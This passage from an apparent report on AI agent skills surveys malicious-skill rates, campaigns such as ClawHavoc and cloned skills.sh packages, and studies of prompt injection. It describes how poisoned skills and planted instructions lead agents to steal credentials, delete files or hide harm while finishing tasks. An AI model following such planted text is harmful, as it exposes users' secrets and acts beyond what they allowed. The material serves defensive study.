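3. Two researchers reviewed those 762 separately and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. They confirmed 157, or 0.16% of the collection.

The sites removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

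The researchers call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. They re-checked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. If the same share of all 4,130 were attacks, there would be about 78 more malicious skills, and the overall rate would rise to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the re-checked skills contained code that never activated during the test. If all such code in the 4,130 candidates were malicious, the rate would be just over 4%, but much of it may be harmless.

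A single publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 skills, each imitating a different company's brand. This affects the study's best-known finding, that 84.2% of the vulnerabilities in the malicious skills (532 of 632) were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in script files. The publisher wrote its skills from one template, and they contained 370 of the 632 vulnerabilities, so the figure could partly reflect one attacker's habits. Even if all 370 were in SKILL.md, though, the other publishers' share would be

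$$\frac{532 - 370}{632 - 370} = \frac{162}{262} \approx 62\%.$$

Most of the problems were therefore in SKILL.md whoever the publisher was.

Some vulnerabilities in SKILL.md don't depend on persuading the model. Liu and colleagues classify only 209 of the 632 vulnerabilities as attacks on the agent's instructions. At least 323 of those in SKILL.md were of other kinds, such as a command that downloads and runs a program. Most of the skills fell into two groups. In 110 skills, the attacker ran outside code, usually to steal keys and passwords, and in 16 the attacker tried to override the agent's instructions. Eight did both.

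### Why the rates run from 0.16% to nearly 20%

Security companies have published much higher rates. According to The Hacker News, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills (12%) among the 2,857 it examined on ClawHub, the marketplace for the self-hosted assistant OpenClaw. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, counted 6,637 malicious skills among 35,878 (18.5%) in October. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* and the antivirus company ESET reported rates between these two. ESET's results appear in Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

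| Who counted | Skills examined in 2026 | Malicious | Share | Sells security products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two public indexes, January | 157 | 0.16% | No |
| ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000, first half of the year | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% | Yes |
| Snyk | 3,984 on major marketplaces, early in the year | 76 | 1.9% | Yes |
| Koi Security, in The Hacker News | 2,857 on ClawHub, February | 341 | 11.9% | Yes |
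| VirusTotal | 35,878 submitted to its service, reported in October | 6,637 | 18.5% | Yes |

The companies benefit from alarming numbers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because ESET's rate is close to the university researchers' rate. The counts cover different things, so they could all be right.

**The registry** matters because one attacker can fill a small marketplace. Of the 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, 335 belonged to a single campaign. Without that campaign, the rate would have been

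$$\frac{341 - 335}{2{,}857 - 335} = \frac{6}{2{,}522} \approx 0.24\%,$$

which is close to the rate on the two larger sites.

The date of a count matters because the number of skills has grown so fast. Paubox's *Researchers find thousands of malicious AI skills as technique spreads* reports that between March and May 2026, the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, and the number of malicious ones rose from about 600 to over 3,000. The malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

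The reported share of dangerous skills depends most on how "dangerous" is defined. In OpenClaw's *ClawHub Security Signals*, 25,504 skills are rated suspicious and only 206 malicious. Snyk found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of skills but confirmed malicious content in 1.9%. A critical flag may also be wrong. flyingpenguin's *ToxicSkills Revisit* describes a tool that re-checked 188 flags that a pattern scanner had rated critical. The tool confirmed nine, but it cannot detect attacks written in plain language.

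The testing method also affects how many malicious skills a study finds. On SkillsMP, Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 of 73,193 skills as malicious in January (0.19%). Chen and colleagues, whose team shared several members with Liu's, found 83 in a sample of 17,022 from the same site in February (0.49%). The second team counted only skills that expose passwords or keys, which should have lowered its rate. But it also tested skills by hand in longer sessions, which may have brought out behavior that a 60-second run missed.

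VirusTotal's 18.5% needs the most careful interpretation because it covers skills submitted for scanning, and people are more likely to submit files they already suspect. ClawHub also submits every skill published there, so the sample mixes suspicious files with ordinary ones. A user who picked a skill at random from a large index would probably face a much lower risk.

VirusTotal's analysis is more useful for what the malicious skills contained. In 62% of them there was no malicious code, only written instructions. VirusTotal found deliberately hidden instructions in 90 of the 6,637 (1.4%), so a person who read the files could have seen the harmful part in most of the others. They might not have recognised it as harmful, though, like the 15 readers who missed every planted instruction in the README experiment.

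All of these rates count skills rather than installations. A malicious skill that nobody installed counts as much as one on thousands of computers, so the rates are a poor measure of how many people an attack reached.

### ClawHavoc, February 2026

The campaign behind the 335 ClawHub skills is known as ClawHavoc. ClawHub let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old publish skills. The attackers offered wallet trackers, video tools, trading bots and programs for Google Workspace, with professional-looking documentation that listed a prerequisite to install.

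On a Mac, that extra program was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. On Windows, it was a keystroke recorder. The attackers wanted keys to cryptocurrency wallets and exchange accounts, login credentials for other computers, and passwords saved in the browser. The Hacker News connects the focus on Macs with reports that people were buying Mac Minis to run OpenClaw around the clock.

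Some of the setup steps told the user to copy a command into a terminal, so the attack could succeed without the agent's help.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills during the same days. A single account had published more than 300 of them, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. The two companies probably found much the same attack, since the dates, numbers and malware match. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, first let users report skills, then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill on the site.

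### The skill said to have reached 26,000 agents, June 2026

*Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a test by AIR, a company that sells security products. Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of AIR built a skill for designing a landing page, the first page a visitor sees on a company's website. They say it took them less than an hour.

1. AIR published the skill with a link to an outside documentation page that it controlled. The skill contained no malicious code.
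2. The company got the skill into a popular marketplace and advertised it on Instagram. Every security scanner that AIR tried rated it safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA.
3. AIR then changed the page behind the link. Agents that used the skill read the new page as part of their instructions and followed it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the new instructions collected only the user's email address. The company AIR claims that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The rest of the story has better support, because Hoppe traced the skill's submission and review on GitHub and found that the file was still available there on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report.

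The test is strong evidence that a one-time review cannot establish that a skill is safe if it depends on outside content. Hoppe also notes that the skill's steps, such as consulting the current documentation, were ones a well-meaning author might write for a new product. A reviewer who rejected every skill with such a step would reject many good ones.

### Cloned skills on skills.sh, August 2026

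Criminals used a similar delay on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes the campaign, which the security company Zenity Labs discovered. The attackers published copies of existing skills under similar names. The copies were harmless until they had built up a good number of downloads. The attackers then changed the skills themselves so that agents collected the user's keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and service accounts and sent them out.

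One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total. One developer may account for many of these by installing a skill on several computers or reinstalling it, and the total may include installs from before the skills became harmful. Zenity Labs could not say how many people lost data, so the total is best read as a sign that the copies had spread widely.

Zenity Labs also found dozens of other skills that were malicious or dangerous, and hundreds of empty packages whose names it believes the attackers had reserved for later use. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills it identified, but users who had already installed them have to delete their copies by hand.

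### Ordinary skills that leak passwords

Careless developers can also write skills that expose a user's passwords. Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP on 12 February 2026, when it had 170,226 skills, and drew a random sample of one in ten. They searched the sampled skills for passwords and keys, then ran the likely cases in a sandbox with fake credentials. In the sample, 520 skills (3.1%) exposed credentials in ways their purpose did not require. Of these, 83 were malicious, and the other 437 came from careless developers. If the sample is representative, the site had more than 4,000 carelessly written skills that leaked credentials.

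The most common mistake in the carelessly written skills was printing an access key, which accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues (73.5%). Developers often have a script print its settings, including the key, to check that it is working. In many ordinary programs this does little harm, because the output appears only in the developer's own terminal. When an agent runs the script, the printed key enters the model's context, and the agent may repeat it to anyone who can ask it a question, or to an attacker who plants an instruction in something it reads later.

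Suppose the `billing-review` skill's author had left a line in `compare_totals.py` that printed the invoice database's password. The review would still be correct, but the password would enter the agent's context each time the script ran.

Chen and colleagues exploited 466 of the 520 cases in their tests, nearly all of them during normal use and without special permissions. In 76.3% of cases, they had to read the instructions and the code together to see the problem. They also found 107 skills in which the author had written a real key directly into the files. Most of those authors have since removed the key, but more than 50 copies that other people had already made of the projects still contained the keys. An author who finds a key in a published skill should cancel it, because deleting the line does not remove it from the copies.

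Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found evidence that carelessness is the more common cause. Of the differences it examined between what skills declare and what they do, it traced 81.1% to developers' oversights and 18.9% to hostile intent.

### When a poisoned skill does its job

Users might not notice an attack if the agent still completes their task. In *One Skill, Two Masters*, Hao, Min and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could complete the user's task and carry out an attacker's action in the same run. They altered one of the agent's available skills without seeing the tasks the agent would later work on. They designed each altered skill to cause one of five harms: disclosing data, changing a record, submitting an unwanted business request, deleting a resource or switching off an audit log. All the targets were dummy files and mock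 services.

The tasks came from SkillsBench and from Skill-Inject, a benchmark of attacks through skills. The agent attempted each combination of task and harm twice, and the attack counted as successful if the agent both completed the task and carried out the harm in at least one attempt.

| Agent | SkillsBench | Skill-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Agents, DeepSeek Pro | 58.7% | 88.8% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 5.5 | 60.9% | 77.9% |
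| Codex, GPT-6 Luna | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 51.7% | 62.6% |

The rate for a single attempt is lower. For Claude Code on SkillsBench, it cannot be higher than 60.9%, the figure for two attempts. If the two attempts are independent runs of the same task, it cannot be lower than

$$1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.609} \approx 37\%.$$

The task results gave users little sign of an attack. On Skill-Inject, agents completed nearly as many tasks when the skill included the harmful action as when it didn't, with a difference of less than four percentage points for every agent. On SkillsBench, the differences ranged from a drop of 7.4 points for DeepSeek and Codex to a rise of 8.3 for Claude Code. In one run, the agent delivered the calendar file the user had asked for, but an unrelated file disappeared.

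A more cautious agent resisted cruder attacks better than the new one. Hao and colleagues ran Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 on 25 of the Skill-Inject tasks because they had seen it inspect added code and reject actions unrelated to the task. Two earlier kinds of attack caused harm in 44.7% and 12.9% of cases, and the agent voiced suspicion in about half of those runs. The new attack caused harm in 71.8% of cases, and the agent voiced suspicion in only 6% of runs. Under all three attacks, it completed at least 97% of the tasks in at least one of two attempts.

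These rates apply to users who have already installed the altered skill, so they do not show how often such attacks happen. Hao and colleagues also left out 41 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, mostly because they would not run properly in their setup. But a single altered skill can do harm across many jobs. When several Skill-Inject tasks shared a skill, the same altered package caused its harm on more than 80% of them on average, with every agent.

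A team that follows the earlier advice on choosing skills and compares pass rates would therefore probably approve a skill like this. To catch it, the team would also have to check which files the agent changed and what it sent over the network during the trial.

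## How small models fare inside a harness

Two of the four agents in Hao and colleagues' experiment ran on cheaper commercial models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Teams choose such models to save money, and some run small open-weight models on their own machines. Both kinds usually make more mistakes than flagship models. It is less clear whether they are also easier to hijack, because reported attack rates for a single small model can range from 0% to over 60%.

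### How errors compound

Most agent tasks take many steps, so a small difference in reliability at each step can become a large difference in results. In the simplest model, a task has $N$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before, and a single failure spoils the result. The chance of success is then

$$P = p^N.$$

Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 took about 45 steps on the ETH Zurich tasks. At that length,

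$$0.99^{45} \approx 64\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.98^{45} \approx 40\%.$$

A model that fails at 2% of its steps instead of 1% is 24 percentage points less likely to complete the whole task. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), even a model that succeeds at 99% of its steps has a less than 50% chance of completing a 69-step task.

Real agents can do better or worse than this formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) links up to 20 jobs in a chain, each depending on earlier ones. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the jobs when it did them one at a time, which predicts a 35% pass rate for a chain of 20, but it passed 72.7% of the chains. Part of the gap arises because grading is based mainly on the final result, so the agent doesn't have to pass every check along the way. The rest seems to be due to the agent's competence.

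Qwen3 30B, an open-weight model that can run on one well-equipped machine, completed 75.8% of short tasks in *Beyond pass@1* (2026). For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicts $0.758^4 \approx 33.0\%$, but the model completed 22.2%. The paper attributes the shortfall to agents' tendency to persist in a wrong tool call or guess once they have made one. That is probably not the whole cause. With GLM-4.5 Air, another model in the study, the share of runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. Those runs had little time to build on an earlier mistake, so the longer tasks were probably harder from the start.

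GPT-5.5 and Qwen3 30B were tested on different benchmarks, so we can't attribute the difference between them to size alone. In *Beyond pass@1*, the average pass rate of ten models fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on the longest. DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, all much larger than Qwen3 30B, stayed at 79% or above.

### What retries and repairs recover

A harness can give the model a second chance. If an agent notices a failed step and puts it right with probability $r$, the step's effective reliability rises to

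$$p' = p + (1 - p)\,r.$$

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites figures for SWE-agent, an early coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. With that recovery rate, a model that gets 98% of its steps right would reach

$$p' = 0.98 + 0.02 \times 0.572 \approx 0.9914, \qquad 0.9914^{45} \approx 68\%,$$

instead of 40%. If it noticed only half of its errors, the figure would be 52%. Noticing is a real obstacle, since the paper also cites an analysis of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors.

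Retrying a failed tool call works only if the fault is temporary. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes tests of seven open-weight models whose tools sometimes returned a wrong answer without an error message. The simplest remedy was to send every call twice and keep the second answer. Agents then completed 60.4% of tasks when the fault lasted for one call, but only 27.0% when it never cleared. The researchers also trained two small models to respond to a warning from the harness. On kinds of fault absent from their training, the models did worse than before, giving confident wrong answers where they had previously declined to answer. The researchers' alternative is for the harness to run its own check queries, which lengthens a faulty run from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds but adds no model calls.

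A retry also cannot supply an ability that the model lacks. In *Harness Engineering as Categorical Architecture* (2026), local models with 8 billion parameters had to submit bug fixes as diffs, and the harness rejected malformed ones. The developers had predicted that sending back the reason for the rejection might rescue 20% to 40% of these submissions, but it rescued none. They expect retries to be more useful for stronger models that only occasionally get the format wrong.

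Repairing a tool call's arguments, as Hermes does when a model writes a number as text, helps only models that make that mistake. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a harness for small open-weight models with a similar repair step, but the step never ran in the paper's tests because the models wrote their numbers correctly.

Other kinds of help can lower scores. When Mingbird kept only the last 2,500 characters of a long command output, the score on one test rose from 0.48 to 0.62, because the model saved the output to a file and read it there. On another test the score fell from 1.00 to 0.35. The model did not save the output that time, and it reported three error lines that were not in the log.

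### Skills as a substitute for size

A written procedure can save a weak model from having to work one out. In SkillsBench, hand-picked skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points. MiniMax M2.7 solved 34.9% of tasks with skills, slightly more than the 32.7% that the stronger GLM 5.1 solved without them. Li and colleagues conclude that skills can partly make up for using a smaller model on procedural tasks. However, a team that can give skills to the small model can usually give them to the large one too, and GLM 5.1 solved 58.4% with skills.

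Their results allow a fuller comparison. The table pairs a weaker and a stronger model from the same developer, all in the OpenHands harness.

| Weaker model / stronger model | Pass rates without skills | Pass rates with skills | Gap without skills, points | Gap with skills, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini / GPT-5.5 | 29.9% / 51.5% | 41.4% / 67.3% | 21.6 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0% / 33.8% | 20.1% / 52.8% | 17.8 | 32.7 |
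| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.5% / 42.1% | 47.2% / 53.1% | 8.6 | 5.9 |
| MiniMax M2.7 / MiniMax M3 | 18.1% / 29.7% | 34.9% / 53.0% | 11.6 | 18.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash / DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.5% / 26.9% | 44.7% / 50.1% | −0.6 | 5.4 |

In three of the five pairs, the weaker model with skills beat the stronger one without them, but GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not. When both models had skills, the gap between them grew in four of the five pairs, so the stronger models generally gained more from skills.

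*A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) reports that a relevant skill substantially narrows the gap between the smaller and flagship models of a family. The evaluation used about 1,000 tasks generated from roughly 500 public skills and covered 19 combinations of agent and model. Skills raised scores by 5 to 22 points, largely because agents followed instructions more closely.

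The difference in testing methods probably explains much of the disagreement. When developers write a task from a skill's own text and give credit for following it, a small model can score well just by following the instructions. SkillsBench checks only the finished result, so the model also has to complete the procedure successfully. A cheaper model with a skill is therefore a reasonable choice for routine work that the skill covers closely, but a more doubtful one for work that requires judgement the skill doesn't supply.

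### Fitting a skill to the model

None of the models in SkillsBench is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, and models closer to that size can do worse with a skill than without one. *SkVM* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in three harnesses. Skills lowered the score on 7% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and on 25% with Qwen3-30B. In a minimal harness, Qwen3-30B did worse with the original skill than with none in 11 of 14 task categories.

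Several kinds of mismatch cause this. A skill for making presentations recommends PptxGenJS, a library called from JavaScript code. Devstral-small, a Mistral model, treated the library as a command-line program and kept running commands that did not exist. Without the skill, it used a Python library it handled well and scored 95 out of 100. Another model could run commands but could not work out relative file paths, which give a file's location from the current folder.

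Missing software also makes small models fail more often than large ones. In one test, the two Qwen models succeeded in only 33% to 67% of runs when a required library was missing. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, but wrote 56% to 69% more output while diagnosing the problem and installing the library.

SkVM rewrites a skill for each combination of model and harness, in the way that a compiler translates one program for different processors. It works in stages:

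1. Chen and colleagues broke the demands that skills make into 26 basic abilities, such as writing shell commands or following a procedure, each with up to three levels. For following a procedure, the lowest level is three steps in order, the next is five to seven steps with branches, and the highest includes loops and checks.
2. Short tests measure which level a given model reaches in a given harness.
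3. Where the skill demands a slightly higher level than the model has, the system makes the instructions more explicit. For the model that could not resolve relative paths, it wrote out the full path each time. If the gap is too wide, it looks for another way to reach the same result.
4. The system checks for missing software and writes a script to install it.
5. After repeated failures, it revises the skill again, using records of what went wrong.

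The first rewrite of the skills raised Qwen3-30B's average score by 88%. After three rounds of revision, the model reached full marks in 10 of the 14 categories. Across all models, rewritten skills lowered the score on 4.5% of tasks, while the originals lowered it on 15%. Each round of revision used new tasks of the same type, so the gains may shrink on tasks less like those the system has seen. Chen and colleagues also evaluated their own system.

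Long text still caused problems. In one category, the system added an example file to the skill that was so long it caused parsing errors and lowered the score. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap commercial model, scored 100 on a scheduling task in the minimal harness but 0 in OpenCode with the same skill, because it wrote one badly formed key in its JSON output. Chen and colleagues attribute the mistake to OpenCode's long tool descriptions, which gave the model much more text to process.

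Multi-step procedures are a more general problem, because 76% of the 15,063 popular skills that Chen and colleagues classified contain steps, branches or dependencies on earlier results. A model that can follow only three steps in order will fail to follow many of these skills correctly.

The model first has to choose the right skill. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, leaving that choice to the model lowered the score of Qwen3.5-397B, a large model, by more than twice as many points as that of Claude Opus 4.6. A small model may waste effort even when the harness has loaded the text for it, as GPT-5.1 mini did when it searched for an AGENTS.md file that was already in its context.

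### Attacks on small open-weight models

The highest attack success rates come from open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), an agent helps a network operator diagnose faults. It reads a ticket, log or chat message in which an attacker may have planted text, then chooses one of six tools. An attack succeeds if the agent chooses an unsafe action, usually an unapproved change to the network's configuration. The paper reports these rates for 80 attacks on each model.

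| Model | No defence | With a warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.25% | 63.75% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.75% | 3.75% |

The warning told the model that text in tickets and logs is untrusted and that risky changes need a verified approval. Much of the danger with Mistral and Llama therefore came from the bare prompt. Half of the attacks were plausible false claims, such as that a manager had approved the change, and a large model without the warning might have accepted some of them too. Shayoni and colleagues did not test a large model, so their rates cannot show whether size matters. When the harness compared each proposed change with the real approval record, none of the three models carried out an unsafe action in any of the 240 attacks.

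*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) includes a large model in its comparison. The tests ran in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, banking, travel and messaging tools. A separate model wrote the attacks and revised them according to how the target responded. The best attacks succeeded in 45.2% of runs against Qwen3-4B and 4.7% against GPT-5. GPT-5 was still vulnerable to repeated attempts, as 30% of the combinations of task and attack succeeded at least once in four independent tries.

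Hofer and colleagues also tried attacks developed against Qwen3-4B on larger Qwen3 models. One type of attack succeeded in 47.5% of runs on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on a version with 235 billion parameters. These models share a developer and a generation, so this is better evidence for an effect of size than a comparison with GPT-5. The comparison still favours the larger models, because it includes only cases in which an attack had already worked on the smallest one.

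Results are mixed for other open-weight families. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models in Mini-SWE-Agent on 40 long tasks, such as debugging and deployment, with attacks planted in files, settings and command output. A language model judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded for pairs of related models.

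| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (open-weight) | 3.2 3B: 29.9% | 3.1 8B: 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 (open-weight) | 12B: 18.7% | 27B: 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 (open-weight) | 14B: 20.9% | 32B: 25.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-Nano: 8.4% | GPT-5: 26.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 17.6% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 23.2% |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5: 8.4% | Sonnet 4.6: 3.2% |

The larger model did better in two of the three open-weight families, by 5 to 8 points, and worse in the third. Qwen3-4B, the most vulnerable model in the AgentDojo experiments, was among the least vulnerable here, at 10.4%, while GPT-5, the most robust model in AgentDojo, did worse than average.

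### Attacks on cheaper commercial models

GPT-5's high attack success rate in *INFUSE* seems to come from diligence. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated planted instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. Attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5-Nano, but it passed the tests on only 21.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62.5% for GPT-5.

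Not every cheap model had a low rate. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest of all 19 models, at 41.9%. Sonnet 4.6's rate of 3.2% is unreliably low because a spending limit cut its runs short.

The pattern also changes with the kind of harm. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in a fictional user's project files and then gave the agent an ordinary task. They ran Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in Codex, ten times for each kind of instruction.

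| What the planted instruction asked for | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that reads and prints the user's private key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Installing an old software package with known security flaws | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Recommending a particular credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 63.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 60.0% |

On average, the weaker Claude model fell for the attacks more often than the stronger one, while the weaker OpenAI model fell for them less often. The OpenAI comparison is between generations, because GPT-5.2 is an older model rather than a cheap one. Both stronger models refused the plainly harmful request every time, but they did much worse on the package, which looked like ordinary setup. GPT-5.5 always recommended the card. Stronger models may be better at recognising obvious harm but no better at questioning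 a plausible instruction.

These samples are small, and when Gadgil and colleagues repeated the private-key test on Haiku as the first session of a longer experiment, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs instead of 80%. In a later session it succeeded every time. Haiku had already written the harmful code into one file, and it became less cautious when it saw that code in the project.

Mixing models can also expose the weaker one to attacks. Opus 4.7 recognised the credit-card instruction as an attack and ignored it, but usually left it in the file and asked the user whether to delete it. If the user then switched to a cheaper model, the instruction would still be there. In the same-attack experiment, planted instructions remained in the files after 96.7% of Opus sequences.

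The largest sample comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5. The cheaper Claude models were more vulnerable, but Haiku was still far more robust than Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's top model in the competition, at 8.5%. Haiku may have had an advantage over the larger Claude models because it ran with its reasoning mode on while theirs was off. In a later test, reasoning made another model, Kimi K2, slightly harder to attack.

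Attackers in the competition could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. These rates are therefore useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how often attacks succeed in everyday use.

### Training, inability and faulty tests

A low attack rate is a reason to trust a model only if it results from the developer training the model to resist. The rate can also be low because the model cannot carry out what the attacker wants or because the test is wrong.

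Guo and colleagues used extra training to make GPT-5-Mini much more robust against human testers without making the model larger. In the competition, scores on a hard science test were only weakly related to attack success rates (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), and Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability. The open-weight models were generally less robust, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. When the organisers replayed a set of successful attacks on every model, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Training does not guarantee robustness, though, because the weaker open-weight group also included SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist injection.

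A model can appear to resist an attack when it has only failed to carry it out. GPT-5.2 scored 0% on the insecure package because it treated the instruction as legitimate but never ran the command. In some runs it even moved the instruction into AGENTS.md, which gave it more authority, and told the user to install the package. *INFUSE* allows a rough check for the same problem because it measures attacks in two ways. Its judge found that planted text influenced Llama 3.2 3B in 29.9% of attacks, but an automatic check found concrete evidence of the intended harm in only 16.2%. For GPT-5, the two figures were nearly equal, at 26.3% and 25.8%. The small model seems to have followed the attacker about as often as GPT-5 but caused the intended harm much less often. For GPT-5.4, however, the automatic check found more successful attacks than the judge did.

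Better tools, retries or a well-fitted skill could help a small model finish both the user's task and an attacker's. In *INFUSE*, models that took more steps on ordinary tasks tended to have higher attack rates ($r \approx 0.50$), but there was no such relation within a single model. None of these studies tested whether improving a harness raises attack rates, so a team should measure them before and after changing one.

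A faulty test can make a small model look far more vulnerable to attack than it is. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark that had reported a 62.8% attack rate for Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark's harness had failed to deliver 39 of the 43 planted texts. It also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted, even if the user's task required that tool. After correcting both faults, Shaw recorded no successful attacks in 43 attempts. The model was able to use its tools, and it read the planted text in 41 of the 43 cases.

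Shaw warns that the result does not mean the model is safe. No successes in 43 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 8%, and the attacks were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the model. One attack succeeded against OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 Terra on the same test, so the difference between the two models could be chance. A third model, Qwen2.5-coder 7B, failed all ten simple checks of whether it could call a tool, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable.

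The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much depends on the test.

| Test | What counted as a successful attack | Rate for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark that Shaw audited | Any use of a tool that the attacker wanted | 62.8% |
| NetInjectBench, no defence | Choosing an unsafe action in a single step | 58.75% |
| INFUSE | Planted text influenced the agent's actions | 22.0% |
| Shaw's corrected harness | A tool call with the attacker's intended effect | 0% |

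NetInjectBench does not have the scoring fault that Shaw found, because none of its attack scenarios included a real approval for the risky change. Its high rate is a genuine result for a model given a bare prompt and plausible false claims. Shaw's attacks were subtler and took several steps, which gave a small model more chances to ignore them or get lost.

### What size predicts

Within a family of open-weight models, the larger version was usually harder to hijack, but the differences were modest, and the larger Qwen2.5 was easier to hijack. The prompt mattered more than size in NetInjectBench, where a short warning cut Mistral-7B's hijack rate by more than 80 percentage points. Small open-weight models are also less likely to have had extensive training against injection. Until a team has tested such a model in its own harness, it should assume that text from strangers can control the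 model, and should not let the model alone decide on actions that are hard to undo.

The developer of a cheaper commercial model is a better guide to its vulnerability to attack than its price. Haiku 4.5 was only slightly more vulnerable than Opus 4.5 in the competition, while in *INFUSE* the cheapest OpenAI and Google models ranged from among the safest to the least safe. Attack rates for these models mean little without their pass rates on ordinary tasks in the same harness. GPT-5-Nano had an attack rate of only 8.4%, but it also failed nearly four fifths of the ordinary tasks.

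## Defences in the harness and in skill marketplaces

Even well-trained models sometimes follow a planted instruction, so harness developers add their own protections. These can act before text enters the context, while the model decides what to do, when the harness checks a tool call, or when a command runs. Skill marketplaces can also test a skill before anyone installs it.

### Keeping text out of the context

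*Folder trust* makes a harness ignore some of a folder's contents until the user marks the folder as trusted. Barbaste and colleagues found that its coverage varies between harnesses. Gemini CLI applies it to a project's instruction files. Pi applies it to a project's skills, extensions and prompts but loads the instruction files regardless, and its documentation warns that Pi cannot protect users from instructions planted there. In Pi, a decision about one folder also covers the folders inside it, unless they have a decision of their own, so trusting a general `projects` folder also covers repositories the user later copies into it.

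Folder trust requires one decision from the user per folder, and it helps most when the user only wants to read a stranger's repository. It does little against a file that arrives later, as in the Downloads attack, because the user trusts the folder rather than each file.

Hermes scans instruction files, saved notes, MCP tool descriptions and newly installed skills for patterns typical of planted instructions. If it finds one in an instruction file, it blocks the whole file. A false alarm removes every legitimate rule in the file, so if a project's AGENTS.md merely describes such attacks, the agent might not see the test command listed there. OpenHands instead keeps text from the repository and marks it as untrusted. This preserves the legitimate rules, but the defence depends on the model acting on the label.

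A harness can also load fewer files automatically, which leaves an attacker fewer places to write. OpenHands reads AGENTS.md, Cursor's rule files and the AGENTS.md files in subfolders, which saves a team from rewriting its rules. At launch, Hermes loads only the first file it finds from a list of accepted names. It adds instruction files from subfolders later as part of tool results, which have the lowest authority. But loading less can leave out useful instructions, as when Codex missed the billing test command in the `shop` example.

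Skills can change after a user has approved them. A harness can guard against this by pinning a version, which means recording a hash (a short code calculated from the skill's files) and checking before each run that the files still produce the same hash. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026) recommends such a check and notes that it breaks skills that update themselves. The check would have caught the altered copies on skills.sh for anyone who had installed the harmless version, but it would have missed AIR's landing-page skill, because AIR changed an outside web page and not the skill's files.

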